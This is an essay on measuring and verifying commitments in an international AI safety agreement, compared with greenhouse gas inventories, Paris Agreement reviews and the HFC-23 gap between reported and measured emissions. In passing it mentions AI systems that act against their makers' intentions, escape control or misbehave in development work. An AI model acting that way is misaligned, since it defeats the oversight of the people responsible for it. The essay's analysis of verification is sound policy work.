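# What an AI safety agreement could measure: the comparison with greenhouse gas emissions

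## What an agreement has to be able to check

Governments make numerical pledges to slow climate change, counting their greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes of CO2 equivalent. This unit converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a set period, usually 100 years. If a country pledges to cut its emissions by 40 million tonnes and cuts them by only 25 million, other countries can see that it fell 15 million tonnes short.

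Governments and companies have also begun to make promises about advanced AI. Many researchers fear that it could cause a catastrophe, for example if someone used an AI system to build a biological weapon, or if a system acted against its makers' intentions and escaped their control. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 governments, the European Union and 16 AI developers signed statements about such severe risks. But these risks have no unit of measurement like the tonne used for emissions, so neither a developer nor anyone else can say how much the developer cut the risk last year.

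Developers publish their risk ratings in words. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raised its rating of the risk that its AI acts against human intentions in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That change in wording could describe a doubling of the risk or a hundredfold increase. An earlier "very low" rating, from February 2026, concerned the danger of AI taking over research and development. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's argument for that rating with access to some unpublished material, and concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the argument did not adequately support it. METR could dispute the reasoning, but it had no measurement of its own to check the rating against.

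The gap is not limited to one company. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on how to model these risks. It lists quantifying how well a safeguard works among the things current practice cannot do, and a climate-style agreement would need that number.

### Free-riding and moral hazard

A stable climate and a world without an AI disaster benefit everybody, including those who didn't pay for them. This encourages free-riding, which means contributing less than one's share to a benefit that others pay for. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to AI. A company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost, while its rivals share the protection. Each company therefore has a reason to spend less than the companies would collectively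 want, and the same is true of countries.

The usual remedy is a bargain in which each party does its share on condition that the others do theirs. This requires the parties to see one another's efforts. If they can't, they face a second problem, moral hazard, which is the incentive to slacken when others can't see how much effort one makes. For example, a driver may stop locking the car once insurance covers theft. Parties that can't see their partners' efforts can't confidently complain about free-riding, retaliate or leave, and an honest party can't prove that it was honest. Suspicion alone may then reduce everyone's effort, a loss that economists have calculated for clean-energy research.

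States have a strong temptation to cheat on an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that whoever builds a more capable AI keeps most of the benefits, while all of humanity bears the catastrophic risk. It therefore argues that political will is not enough, since a country may sign and then cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states may not sign at all if they cannot tell who complies.

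Companies have already faced this problem. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, included a promise to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do whatever other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some further commitments hold only where it can be "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

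One can read this as a sensible response to a collective problem, or as a company dropping a burdensome promise and using its rivals as an excuse. Without some measure of what each developer does for safety, outsiders can't easily tell which reading is right, and Anthropic can't easily tell when its own condition holds.

### How developers make a model, and what they do to make it safer

The AI systems in question are general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train such a model rather than writing its rules by hand. Developers start with a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an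 algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, which developers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might have a model try to break into a simulated company network and record how far it gets. Developers can't get this information by inspecting the model's weights, because the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the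 world.

Safety effort is whatever a developer or state does to lower the risk from its AI systems, such as research, testing, security and delay. Anthropic gives examples in its policy. The company filters users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways around the filters. It plans unconventional security research to keep the world's best-resourced attackers from stealing a model's weights. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of misconduct by employees or AI systems.

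These measures are hard to add up. A filter, a security project that may well fail and a well-searched log address different dangers, so the hours or dollars spent on each are a poor guide to their relative worth. Holding back a dangerous model for six months could matter more than all the other measures, yet it would hardly show in a safety budget.

### Inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes

The parties to an agreement have to choose a monitored quantity, the number they use to decide whether a party has kept its promise. They can measure it at four points between effort and harm: inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are money, staff and chips. Activities are what people do with those inputs, such as running tests and following rules. Outputs, for AI, are a model's measured behaviour. Outcomes are the harm itself, or the risk of it.

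| Point of measurement | In climate policy | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money for clean-energy research | Training compute; AI chips; money, staff or compute for safety |
| Activities | Filing reports, passing reviews | Running evaluations; keeping logs; letting in outside assessors |
| Outputs | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Evaluation results |
| Outcomes | Warming and the damage from it | Likelihood and size of a catastrophe |

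A tonne of carbon dioxide is an output, so it is a proxy for what matters, the warming it causes, which is harder to measure. It is a good proxy because the atmosphere mixes the gas, so a tonne emitted in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Peru.

Among the AI inputs, training compute and chips go into making models powerful, and so potentially dangerous, whereas a safety budget goes into protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would cap the scale of training in FLOP and set up a system for tracking chips. Such a cap limits the size of a training run but not how carefully people conduct it. A safety budget does show some care, because somebody chose to spend the money, but it doesn't show what the money bought.

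Many of the promises companies make today are to carry out certain activities. Of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine cover how often the company will run evaluations and all twelve have arrangements for accountability. An inspector can confirm that a company ran a test, but the test may have been weak.

Evaluation results are closer to the harm, roughly as close as a tonne of greenhouse gas is to warming. But physics determines how much warming a tonne causes, while the path from a test result to a catastrophe depends on who gets hold of the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues call a model's capabilities sources of risk rather than risks. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow.

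Could an agreement skip the proxies and count risk directly? Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, made a serious attempt, with expected harm as the common unit for the misuse of AI. For each route of attack they multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

The expected harm per year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The AI system's contribution is the difference between this total in a world with the system and in a world without it. In an invented example, 10,000 attempts a year without the AI, a 1% success rate and $2 million of damage per success give an expected harm of $200 million a year. If the AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the total rises to $600 million, and the AI accounts for $400 million of it.

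The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. For cyberattacks, the researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, a thirtieth of the central estimate. Many of the other values are the researchers' own assumptions, offered as illustrations. For biological weapons, one of the dangers people fear most, they found too little evidence to support any number. Even the best available unit is therefore too imprecise to check a promised 20% cut, because its baseline for cybercrime has a tenfold range before the effect of AI is included.

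### A budget for catastrophe

People on the forum LessWrong argued over the comparison with carbon dioxide a decade ago. *Risk Contracts* (SquirrelInHell, 2016) proposed treating the chance of destroying the world the way governments treat CO2. Everyone would get a small budget of risk (five chances in a trillion, in the post's example) and deduct the risk of each action they took. They could buy and sell what was left, an idea since revived as tradable permits for training compute.

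A commenter objected that CO2 emissions are "both easy to measure and their effects are roughly linear", and that perceived risk is neither. By "linear", the commenter meant that each participant's emissions are so small next to the total that each extra tonne has about the same effect as the last, not that the climate as a whole responds linearly. A probability of catastrophe is far harder to estimate, especially if the danger comes from conflict, because it is unclear whether threatening an opponent makes the end of the world more or less likely.

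Probabilities also don't add up the way tonnes do. Suppose someone plays seven rounds of Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spinning the cylinder before each round. Adding the risks gives 7/6, but a probability can't exceed 1. The actual probability of dying is 1 − (5/6)^7, or about 72%, so the size of the debit depends on whether the bookkeeper enters the rounds as seven events or one.

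SquirrelInHell answered that this hardly matters when the probabilities are small, which is correct. Two independent risks of one in a million add up to two in a million, with an error of one in a trillion. On measurement, SquirrelInHell replied that we don't need to know a risk exactly if we can be reasonably certain of an upper limit. Rocket engineers, as SquirrelInHell understood it, use estimates of how often components fail to decide how many spares to build in. Some calculation is better than none, even if it relies on an imperfect proxy.

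That is surely right but incomplete. Another participant brought up Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models had rated its risk as low. If a model sets the price of risk, this commenter argued, people take less of the risk the model counts and often more of the risk it leaves out. The two positions are compatible. A measure with a constant error can still show change, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy still shows whether a diet works, but it stops being useful once the people being measured can influence the error.

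### Five questions

The forum dispute was about measuring danger. An agreement also has to deal with parties who have secrets and reasons to cheat. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong with a monitored quantity:

1. Can people count it in one unit?
2. Can outsiders check it without the party's help?
3. Can they assign it to a party?
4. Does it add up across parties and track the harm?
5. Is it costly to fake?

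Parties can agree on rules without a unit of measurement, and inspectors can still find that someone broke them. But the parties need a unit to bargain over amounts, as when one country offers a 10% cut in exchange for another's 15%.

Being able to check a party's compliance without its help matters because its own reports are reliable only if it is honest. Other countries can measure greenhouse gases that drift across their borders, but safety effort mostly happens inside offices and on private computers. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on proprietary internal tests, which makes it hard for a third party to confirm whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Giving inspectors access can also expose sensitive information, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists as a central obstacle to many forms of verification.

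Assigning a quantity to a party is harder than it sounds. Greenhouse gas in the air isn't labeled with the country that emitted it. In AI, a company from one country may train its model on rented chips in another, so it is unclear which country the training should count toward. Credit for safety research is also hard to assign when one laboratory publishes a method and five others adopt it.

The climate comparison may be most misleading on whether efforts can be added up. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods, which sorts them by whose effort counts. Climate protection depends on the total effort of all countries, keeping nuclear materials secure on the least careful country, defence against an asteroid on a single successful attempt, and a ban on nuclear tests on everyone holding back. AI safety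 has something of each. AI Impacts compares the technical problem of controlling a very capable system to the asteroid, since one good solution might serve everyone, and treats the temptation to seize the benefits for one's own country as a matter of mutual restraint. Anthropic's worry about the developers with the weakest protections is closer to the nuclear materials case. Where that worry is justified, even a perfect unit of safety effort would not make the total a good measure, because the care taken by five laboratories does not offset the danger from a reckless sixth.

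A measure is hard to fake when pretending to comply takes nearly as much effort as complying. To pass off a coal plant as closed while satellites monitor it, a government has to stop burning coal there, which more or less means closing the plant. Safety staffing is easier to fake, because a company can rename a product team a safety team in an afternoon.

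## National emissions inventories and their review under the Paris Agreement

Governments directly measure only a small part of their countries' greenhouse gas emissions. They calculate the rest from records, such as how much coal power stations burned and how many cows farmers kept. The result is an emissions inventory, a yearly account of a country's emissions by source. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which each country sets its own climate pledge, inventories are the main evidence countries have of what the others are doing.

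### How a tonne gets into an inventory

Most lines of an inventory come from one multiplication:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

The activity data record how much of an activity took place, such as the tonnes of coal burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas each unit of activity releases. Countries can develop their own factors or use the defaults in the 2006 guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

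Suppose a country's power stations burn a million tonnes of bituminous coal in a year. By the IPCC's defaults, a tonne of this coal yields 25.8 gigajoules of heat, and each gigajoule comes with 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide:

1,000,000 tonnes × 25.8 GJ per tonne × 94.6 kg per GJ ≈ 2.44 million tonnes of CO2

The carbon dioxide weighs more than the coal because each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms from the air. Burning the coal also releases methane and nitrous oxide, which add about 11,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, less than half a percent.

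Now suppose that the country is in western Europe and also has a million dairy cows. The default factor there is 117 kg of methane per cow per year, most of it belched, so the herd emits 117,000 tonnes of methane. To compare that with the coal, the compilers need an exchange rate between the gases. Paris reports use the IPCC's figure that a tonne of methane traps 28 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years:

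117,000 tonnes × 28 ≈ 3.28 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent

On this count, the cows do about a third more damage than the coal. But the 100-year period is a choice, and a shorter one makes methane look worse, because methane breaks down in about a decade while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Over 20 years, the factor in the same IPCC assessment is 84, and the cows do four times as much damage as the coal. Both figures are valid, but governments needed a single rate, and the physics narrowed the options enough for them to agree on one. Negotiators would have no physics to start from if they wanted a rate between a filter on dangerous questions and a well-guarded set of model weights.

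### Why some tonnes are better known than others

The coal figure is close to right because the coal's sale was recorded, the buyer probably tested its heat content before paying, and nearly all the carbon in the fuel ends up in the air. The IPCC's 95% range for the coal emission factor is 89.5 to 99.7 kg of CO2 per gigajoule, which puts emissions in the example between 2.31 and 2.57 million tonnes.

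There are no sales records for the methane that cattle breathe out, so it has to be estimated. The amount depends on breed, feed and milk yield, and the IPCC warns that its default emission factors for cattle are unlikely to be accurate to better than 30% and may be off by 50%. Leaks from gas wells and pipelines are just as hard to estimate. A few faulty valves can release much of the total, and a compiler who multiplies the number of valves by an average will miss them.

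The IPCC's 2022 assessment estimated the uncertainty in global emissions, at 90% confidence, as roughly ±8% for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, ±30% for methane, ±60% for nitrous oxide (much of it from fertilised soil) and ±70% for carbon dioxide from land use.

Land use has a further problem that better measurement alone can't fix. *Critical adjustment of land mitigation pathways for assessing countries' climate progress* (Grassi et al., 2021) found that national inventories and global models differ by about 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly a tenth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of which carbon uptake counts as human-caused. Trees grow faster when the air holds more carbon dioxide, and countries credit themselves with that extra growth in any forest they count as managed. Global modellers treat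 it as a natural response and don't credit it to any country. A country with a lot of forest can therefore appear much closer to zero emissions in its own inventory than in a model, without breaking any rule.

These errors often have less effect on a measured percentage cut than on the reported total. If a factor is 30% too high every year, a 10% cut still shows up as a 10% cut. But even with a good unit, an inventory misses improvements that its factors don't capture. Suppose farmers give their cows a feed additive that reduces methane. An inventory that multiplies the number of cows by 117 kg will show no change, and the country can reduce the reported figure only by keeping fewer cows. To get credit for the additive, it has to replace the default with a method that takes feed into account, and then pay to collect the data every year.

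### Report, review and questions

The agreement's transparency system starts with a biennial transparency report from each country. The report contains the country's emissions inventory and describes its progress towards its pledge. Richer countries also report the support they gave to poorer ones. The least developed countries and small island states may file when they choose.

Specialists from other countries then spend a week on a technical expert review of the report, usually in the country concerned. UNFCCC, the secretariat of the UN climate convention, lists 82 such reviews up to 19 May 2026, 65 of them held in the country. Developing countries may choose a centralised review instead, and several of the largest did. The experts who reviewed China's report in September 2025 met in Bonn, as did those for Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan.

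The reviewers may examine whether the report follows the common rules, for instance whether the inventory leaves out a source such as landfills or uses an outdated emission factor. They also consider the country's progress on its pledge, list possible improvements and help developing countries work out what training they need. The rulebook that governments adopted in 2018 bars reviewers from making political judgements and from assessing whether a pledge or the policies behind it are adequate. If a developing country reports in less detail and says it lacks the capacity to do more, they also may not question that claim. *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026), a text by the UN Climate Change secretariat published by EnviroNews Nigeria, describes the reviews as "facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty".

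In the third step, governments question one another. At the session in June 2026, 37 countries presented their reports and 25 Parties (the agreement's word for its members) submitted 148 questions, an average of four per presenting country, according to UN Climate Change's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). About half the questions concerned policies and pledges, and about a fifth concerned the legal and institutional arrangements for reporting. Delegates could also join 14 rounds of five-minute conversations, and the session seems to have been more collegial than adversarial.

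The Paris Agreement also has a compliance committee, which can open a case when a country misses a deadline. It can't fine or suspend anyone, and UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes it as non-adversarial and non-punitive. If a country's reports repeatedly depart from the rules, the committee may take up the matter only with that country's consent. As of July 2026, its members were still discussing how serious a departure must be to qualify.

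### The record so far

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. The *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) of PAICC, the compliance committee, shows that eighteen months later, 105 of the 119 Parties with a binding deadline had filed everything required. Of the 75 least developed countries and small island states, 28 had reported although they didn't have to. By November, the total had reached 140, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the COP31 climate summit in Antalya. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the summit failed to agree on a proposed "pact", but this doesn't affect the count.

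Fewer Parties have reached each later step. Reviewers had finished 50 reviews by the end of 2025 and 112 by November 2026, when 80 Parties had reached the stage of multilateral questions. Neither India nor Russia had a review by May 2026. In July the committee calculated that, after the November session, 108 Parties would still have to answer questions on their first reports, although second reports are due on 31 December 2026. Since a report filed on time in 2024 could end with emissions from 2022, some governments will be answering questions about figures that are five years old.

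In July, 14 Parties still had an overdue report or part of one. UN Climate Change's summary gives their number but doesn't name them, which puts only mild pressure on them. The other countries that haven't reported are poor countries and small islands that are allowed to report later. Coverage by share of emissions is better than these counts suggest. According to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*, 109 reports that arrived before the November 2025 summit came from countries with about 75% of the world's 2020 emissions.

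The committee's letters may have prompted some governments to file. In 2025 it opened 208 cases, counting missing pledges and missing reports separately, and wrote to the governments concerned. Between October 2025 and March 2026, governments submitted 75 new pledges and 13 of the mandatory reports. It's hard to know how many of these governments would have filed anyway, especially since a climate summit fell in the middle of the period. Twelve Parties had answered none of the committee's letters by July. C2ES, an American climate think tank, counted about 59 cases still open by August.

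### Who does the counting

Compiling an inventory takes people who know where to find the fuel statistics, and many countries have very few of them. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) draws on the reports of 91 developing countries and on submissions from governments. More than 20 of the governments depend on a small group of trained experts, so an office can lose its institutional knowledge when a few people resign. Many hire foreign consultants to compile the inventory. Funding tends to come project by project, which pays for a report but not for the office that should write the next one. A group of Parties added that the reporting software suits large emitters but handles the small emissions figures of island states poorly.

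Rich countries can have this problem too. The United States has one of the best systems for counting emissions, but may dismantle it. Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, about 8,200 facilities, fuel suppliers and carbon storage sites send yearly data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Most of the facilities emit at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, and they calculate their emissions by methods that the EPA prescribes. The agency checks the data, asks about anything that looks wrong and publishes the results. It has also used the data to compile what E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* calls the world's most complete greenhouse gas inventory.

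In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the programme's 47 source categories. In the remaining category, oil and gas, local gas distributors would stop reporting permanently and everyone else would stop until the 2034 reporting year. The proposal drew more than 50,000 comments. In February 2026 the agency issued a final rule moving the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October, and said it expected to decide on the rest of the proposal by July (Federal Register, 2026). It had not decided by then, and on 8 October it moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, which it said would give it more time to consider the comments (EPA, 2026). The programme still exists in law, but no reporting deadline has come due since May 2025.

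The EPA has failed to release the US national inventory two years in a row, and researchers at the University of Maryland compiled a substitute, according to *The University of Maryland steps up* (Lyon, 2026). The United States has also left the Paris Agreement and is not on the list of Parties in the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026). About 40 of the Parties on that list had filed new inventories by 20 May 2026.

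The Maryland report shows that outsiders can reconstruct much of an inventory if they can get the underlying statistics. They can do this best for emissions from burning fuel. For leaks and industrial gases, they need information from operators, which the facility programme collects. A university also can't answer other governments' questions on behalf of the US government.

Many oil and gas companies responded to the proposal by publicly asking the EPA to keep the programme. Meanwhile, the industry lobbied to weaken its methane rules, as Santarsiero and Braun describe in *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026), using documents from a freedom of information request. A 2024 revision changed how companies must calculate their methane emissions. One consultant predicted that it would raise some companies' reported emissions four to ten times, while another expected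 an increase of about 16%. The gas producer EQT cited the new rule as one reason for its higher methane figure in 2025. A change of method can therefore alter a company's reported emissions even if its actual emissions stay the same. Companies that want a figure their investors will accept have good reason to support keeping the programme while trying to change its methods.

### Whether reporting changes what anyone does

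When the EPA delayed the reporting deadline in February, it argued that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment", as ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026* reported. That is true in the sense that the programme doesn't require anyone to emit less, but economists who studied what happened after facilities began to report found an effect.

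*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) estimated that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% once the data were public, apparently because managers could compare their plants with those of competitors. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared American power plants inside and outside the reporting programme and found that the reporting plants lowered their rate of carbon dioxide emissions by 7%. However, companies that owned both kinds of plant shifted some emissions to those that didn't have to report, so part of the improvement wasn't a real reduction. The exempt plants are also smaller, which makes them an imperfect comparison group in years when cheap gas was replacing coal. Even allowing for this, the result is respectable for a rule that only requires companies to report data.

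Governments have less to fear from one another than companies have from the investors and customers who read their numbers. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the Paris approach in a laboratory in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Players proposed a target for their group, pledged contributions to a common fund and then decided how much to pay. When they knew that a review was coming, they set higher targets and pledged more, but they paid about the same. Governments may care more about their reputations than laboratory players do, because they deal with the same neighbours for decades, but the result is close to what critics expect of Paris.

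Critics object that identifying a free-riding country doesn't stop it from free-riding. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) found in an economic model that, without penalties for countries that stay out, the only stable coalitions were those that cut emissions very little. The Paris rules don't address this problem. To the extent that the compliance committee enforces anything, it enforces the duties to submit a pledge, file reports and appear for questions. It can't act against a country for rising emissions if the country reports them accurately and on time.

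Defenders can point to the Antalya draft, in which negotiators noted that expected warming had fallen from more than 4°C, in some projections from before the agreement, to around 2.6°C. But the lower figure assumes that countries fully carry out their plans, and cheaper solar panels deserve some of the credit. A better defence is that penalties need data, so a reporting system can be worth having before anyone agrees on a penalty. The United States wrote a rule that would have charged oil and gas companies for methane, based on the emissions they reported. EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* records that Congress struck it down in March 2025. The officials who wrote the rule considered the data good enough to bill companies, but the rule lost political support.

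### How inventories answer the five questions

People can count emissions in one unit, although the unit rests on an agreed period of 100 years as well as on physics.

Outsiders can check part of a country's emissions inventory without its help. They can make a fair estimate of carbon dioxide from burning fuel using fuel statistics and trading partners' records, and scientists can check reported emissions of some other gases against atmospheric measurements. The official reviewers, however, work mostly from information the country provides.

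Emissions are easy to assign to a country because they count where the gas escapes. Nobody has to argue about which country a power station's emissions belong to, as they might about a model that a foreign company trained on rented chips. But the rule also lets a country lower its own total by closing a steel mill and importing the steel, perhaps without lowering the world's total, and it leaves fuel for international flights and shipping out of every national total.

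Emissions measured in tonnes can be added across countries. The total tracks warming well for fossil fuels but poorly for forests, where national figures and global models differ by billions of tonnes.

A government would find it hard to falsify its fuel emissions, because the false figures would have to agree with tax records, customs records and the books of foreign suppliers. Figures for cattle, leaks and forests are much easier to distort, since a convenient emission factor or a generous definition may be enough, without any false entries. A government can also stop counting its emissions, and the Paris Agreement has no penalty for that.

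## Checking reported emissions against the air: HFC-23, CFC-11 and methane

An emissions inventory is only as accurate as the records and emission factors used to compile it. For some gases, scientists can also calculate emissions by measuring how much of the gas is in the air. For HFC-23, the results of the two methods agreed for twenty years and then diverged.

Most HFC-23 (trifluoromethane) is an unwanted byproduct of making HCFC-22, an older refrigerant now used mainly as a raw material for Teflon and similar plastics. To make HCFC-22, chemical plants replace two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine. In some molecules the reaction replaces all three, which yields HFC-23. Plants produce 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22.

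Over 100 years, a tonne of HFC-23 causes as much warming as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank, though other assessments put the figure nearer 12,700. The gas stays in the air for more than two centuries. It is cheap to destroy. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* used Chinese government data to estimate that running an incinerator costs 30 to 60 cents per tonne of CO2 equivalent. A well-run incinerator destroys 99.9% of the gas. Most HFC-23 probably comes from a small number of plants, about two dozen of them in China.

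Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone-layer treaty, has required countries that have ratified it to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" and to report what escapes. Because the gas has few sources and costs little to destroy, this should be one of the easiest climate promises to keep.

### From concentrations to tonnes

The measurements come from AGAGE, a network of stations, many of them on remote coasts and islands. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. Up to twelve times a day, an instrument at each station separates the gases in an air sample and identifies them by the mass of their fragments. Before and after each sample, the instrument measures a reference gas of known composition to check whether it has drifted.

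One can do a rough version of the global calculation on paper. The figures come from the Montreal Protocol's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 the air contained 36.8 parts per trillion of HFC-23, 0.97 more than the year before. One part per trillion of the whole atmosphere is about 12,400 tonnes of this gas, so the amount in the air grew by about 12,000 tonnes. Natural processes also removed about 2,000 of the roughly 456,000 tonnes already there, since the gas has an average lifetime of about 228 years.

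emissions = growth of the stock + natural loss ≈ 12,000 + 2,000 = 14,000 tonnes

The scientists calculated emissions of 14,200 ± 700 tonnes using a model of how air moves between 12 boxes of the atmosphere. They didn't use any government's report for that year. Satellite data provide a check on the trend. Between 2012 and 2024, the Canadian satellite SCISAT recorded an average increase of 1.03 parts per trillion a year high in the tropical atmosphere, while the ground stations recorded 1.07.

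The global total doesn't show who emitted the gas. To find out, scientists use inverse modelling. They work back from measured concentrations, using a model of the winds, to where the gas was emitted and how much. They need a station downwind of the likely sources. The Gosan station, on the South Korean island of Jeju, receives clean ocean air on some days and air from Chinese, Korean or Japanese industrial areas on others.

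The model traces each air sample back along its path and calculates how much emissions from each region would raise the reading. Suppose that, with today's wind, every 1,000 tonnes a year from eastern China would add 2 parts per trillion at Gosan. If the reading is 10 parts per trillion above the clean-air level, eastern China is emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year. A single reading is weak evidence, because the modelled wind may be wrong or the gas may come from another source along the same path. Scientists therefore combine thousands of readings taken under different winds and look for the pattern of emissions that fits them best. They usually start with a prior estimate and use the readings to correct it. If air from a region rarely reaches the station, the result for that region stays close to the prior estimate.

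### Agreement until 2014, then a gap

Between 1995 and 2014, HFC-23 emissions calculated from the air differed from those expected from reports by an average of only 700 ± 1,000 tonnes a year. The two stayed close even though emissions changed a lot. Stanley and colleagues' records show global emissions falling from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009. Rich countries cut their emissions, and in 2010 and 2011 plants in developing countries, mostly in China, destroyed nearly 10,000 tonnes a year. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, inspectors verified that destruction, and rich countries bought credits for it to count towards their own targets.

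The credits for destroying waste gas were worth far more than the incineration cost, so a plant could profit from making more of the gas. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015), by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, found that Russian plants in a related scheme generated more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. Even if inspectors certified every destroyed tonne correctly, a company could still be rewarded for gas it need not have made.

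The credited destruction ended by the end of 2014. China then reported that it had cut its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017, and India ordered its producers to incinerate the gas from October 2016. Stanley and colleagues calculated that, if these reports were right, global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Instead they reached a record 15,900 ± 900 tonnes in 2018. China's reported cuts could be real only if emissions had risen by 780% in developed countries or by 690% in India, or if someone was making a large amount of HCFC-22 without reporting it.

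By about 2019 the gap between reports and air had grown from almost nothing to around 15,000 tonnes a year. In 2023 it was between 11,400 and 12,800 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues give these regional figures for 2023:

| Region | Emissions calculated from the air (tonnes) | Reported emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 900 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | under 10 |
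| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20 (for 2022) |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | about 10 (all of Japan) |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |

Eastern China accounts for about 40% of the gap. Several rich European countries together emitted about seven times what they reported, though the amounts are small, and Australia seems to have reported too much.

The regional estimates together account for only 43% of global emissions, even though the countries they wholly or partly cover generated 93% of the HFC-23 that governments reported producing as a by-product. Some of the missing gas may come from parts of China that the Gosan station can't observe, since nobody knows what share of the country's emissions reaches it. Some may come from Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, which have no estimates from air measurements after 2019. Or it may come from a source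 that nobody has identified.

The newest figures are similar. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), a report by the treaty's industry and engineering experts, the air measurements imply emissions of 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2024. Governments reported 1,003 tonnes, of which China reported 938. Adding every other source the experts knew of brought the total to only 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. That leaves about 10,000 tonnes a year unexplained, equivalent to roughly 130 to 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

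### Where the missing gas may come from

Nobody has established the cause. Plants may destroy less HFC-23 than they report, somebody may be making HCFC-22 in secret, or a known process may release more than the experts think. Some newer refrigerants break down in the air and form HFC-23, but they account for at most about 215 tonnes a year, which is too little to matter. The technology panel looked for an industry that began or grew sharply around 2015 and didn't find one.

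The gap opened as the market for destruction credits closed, which suggests that some companies switched off their incinerators when the payments stopped. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) says the experts told delegates that any such link would be speculative. The timing doesn't establish whether any plants vented gas, or which ones.

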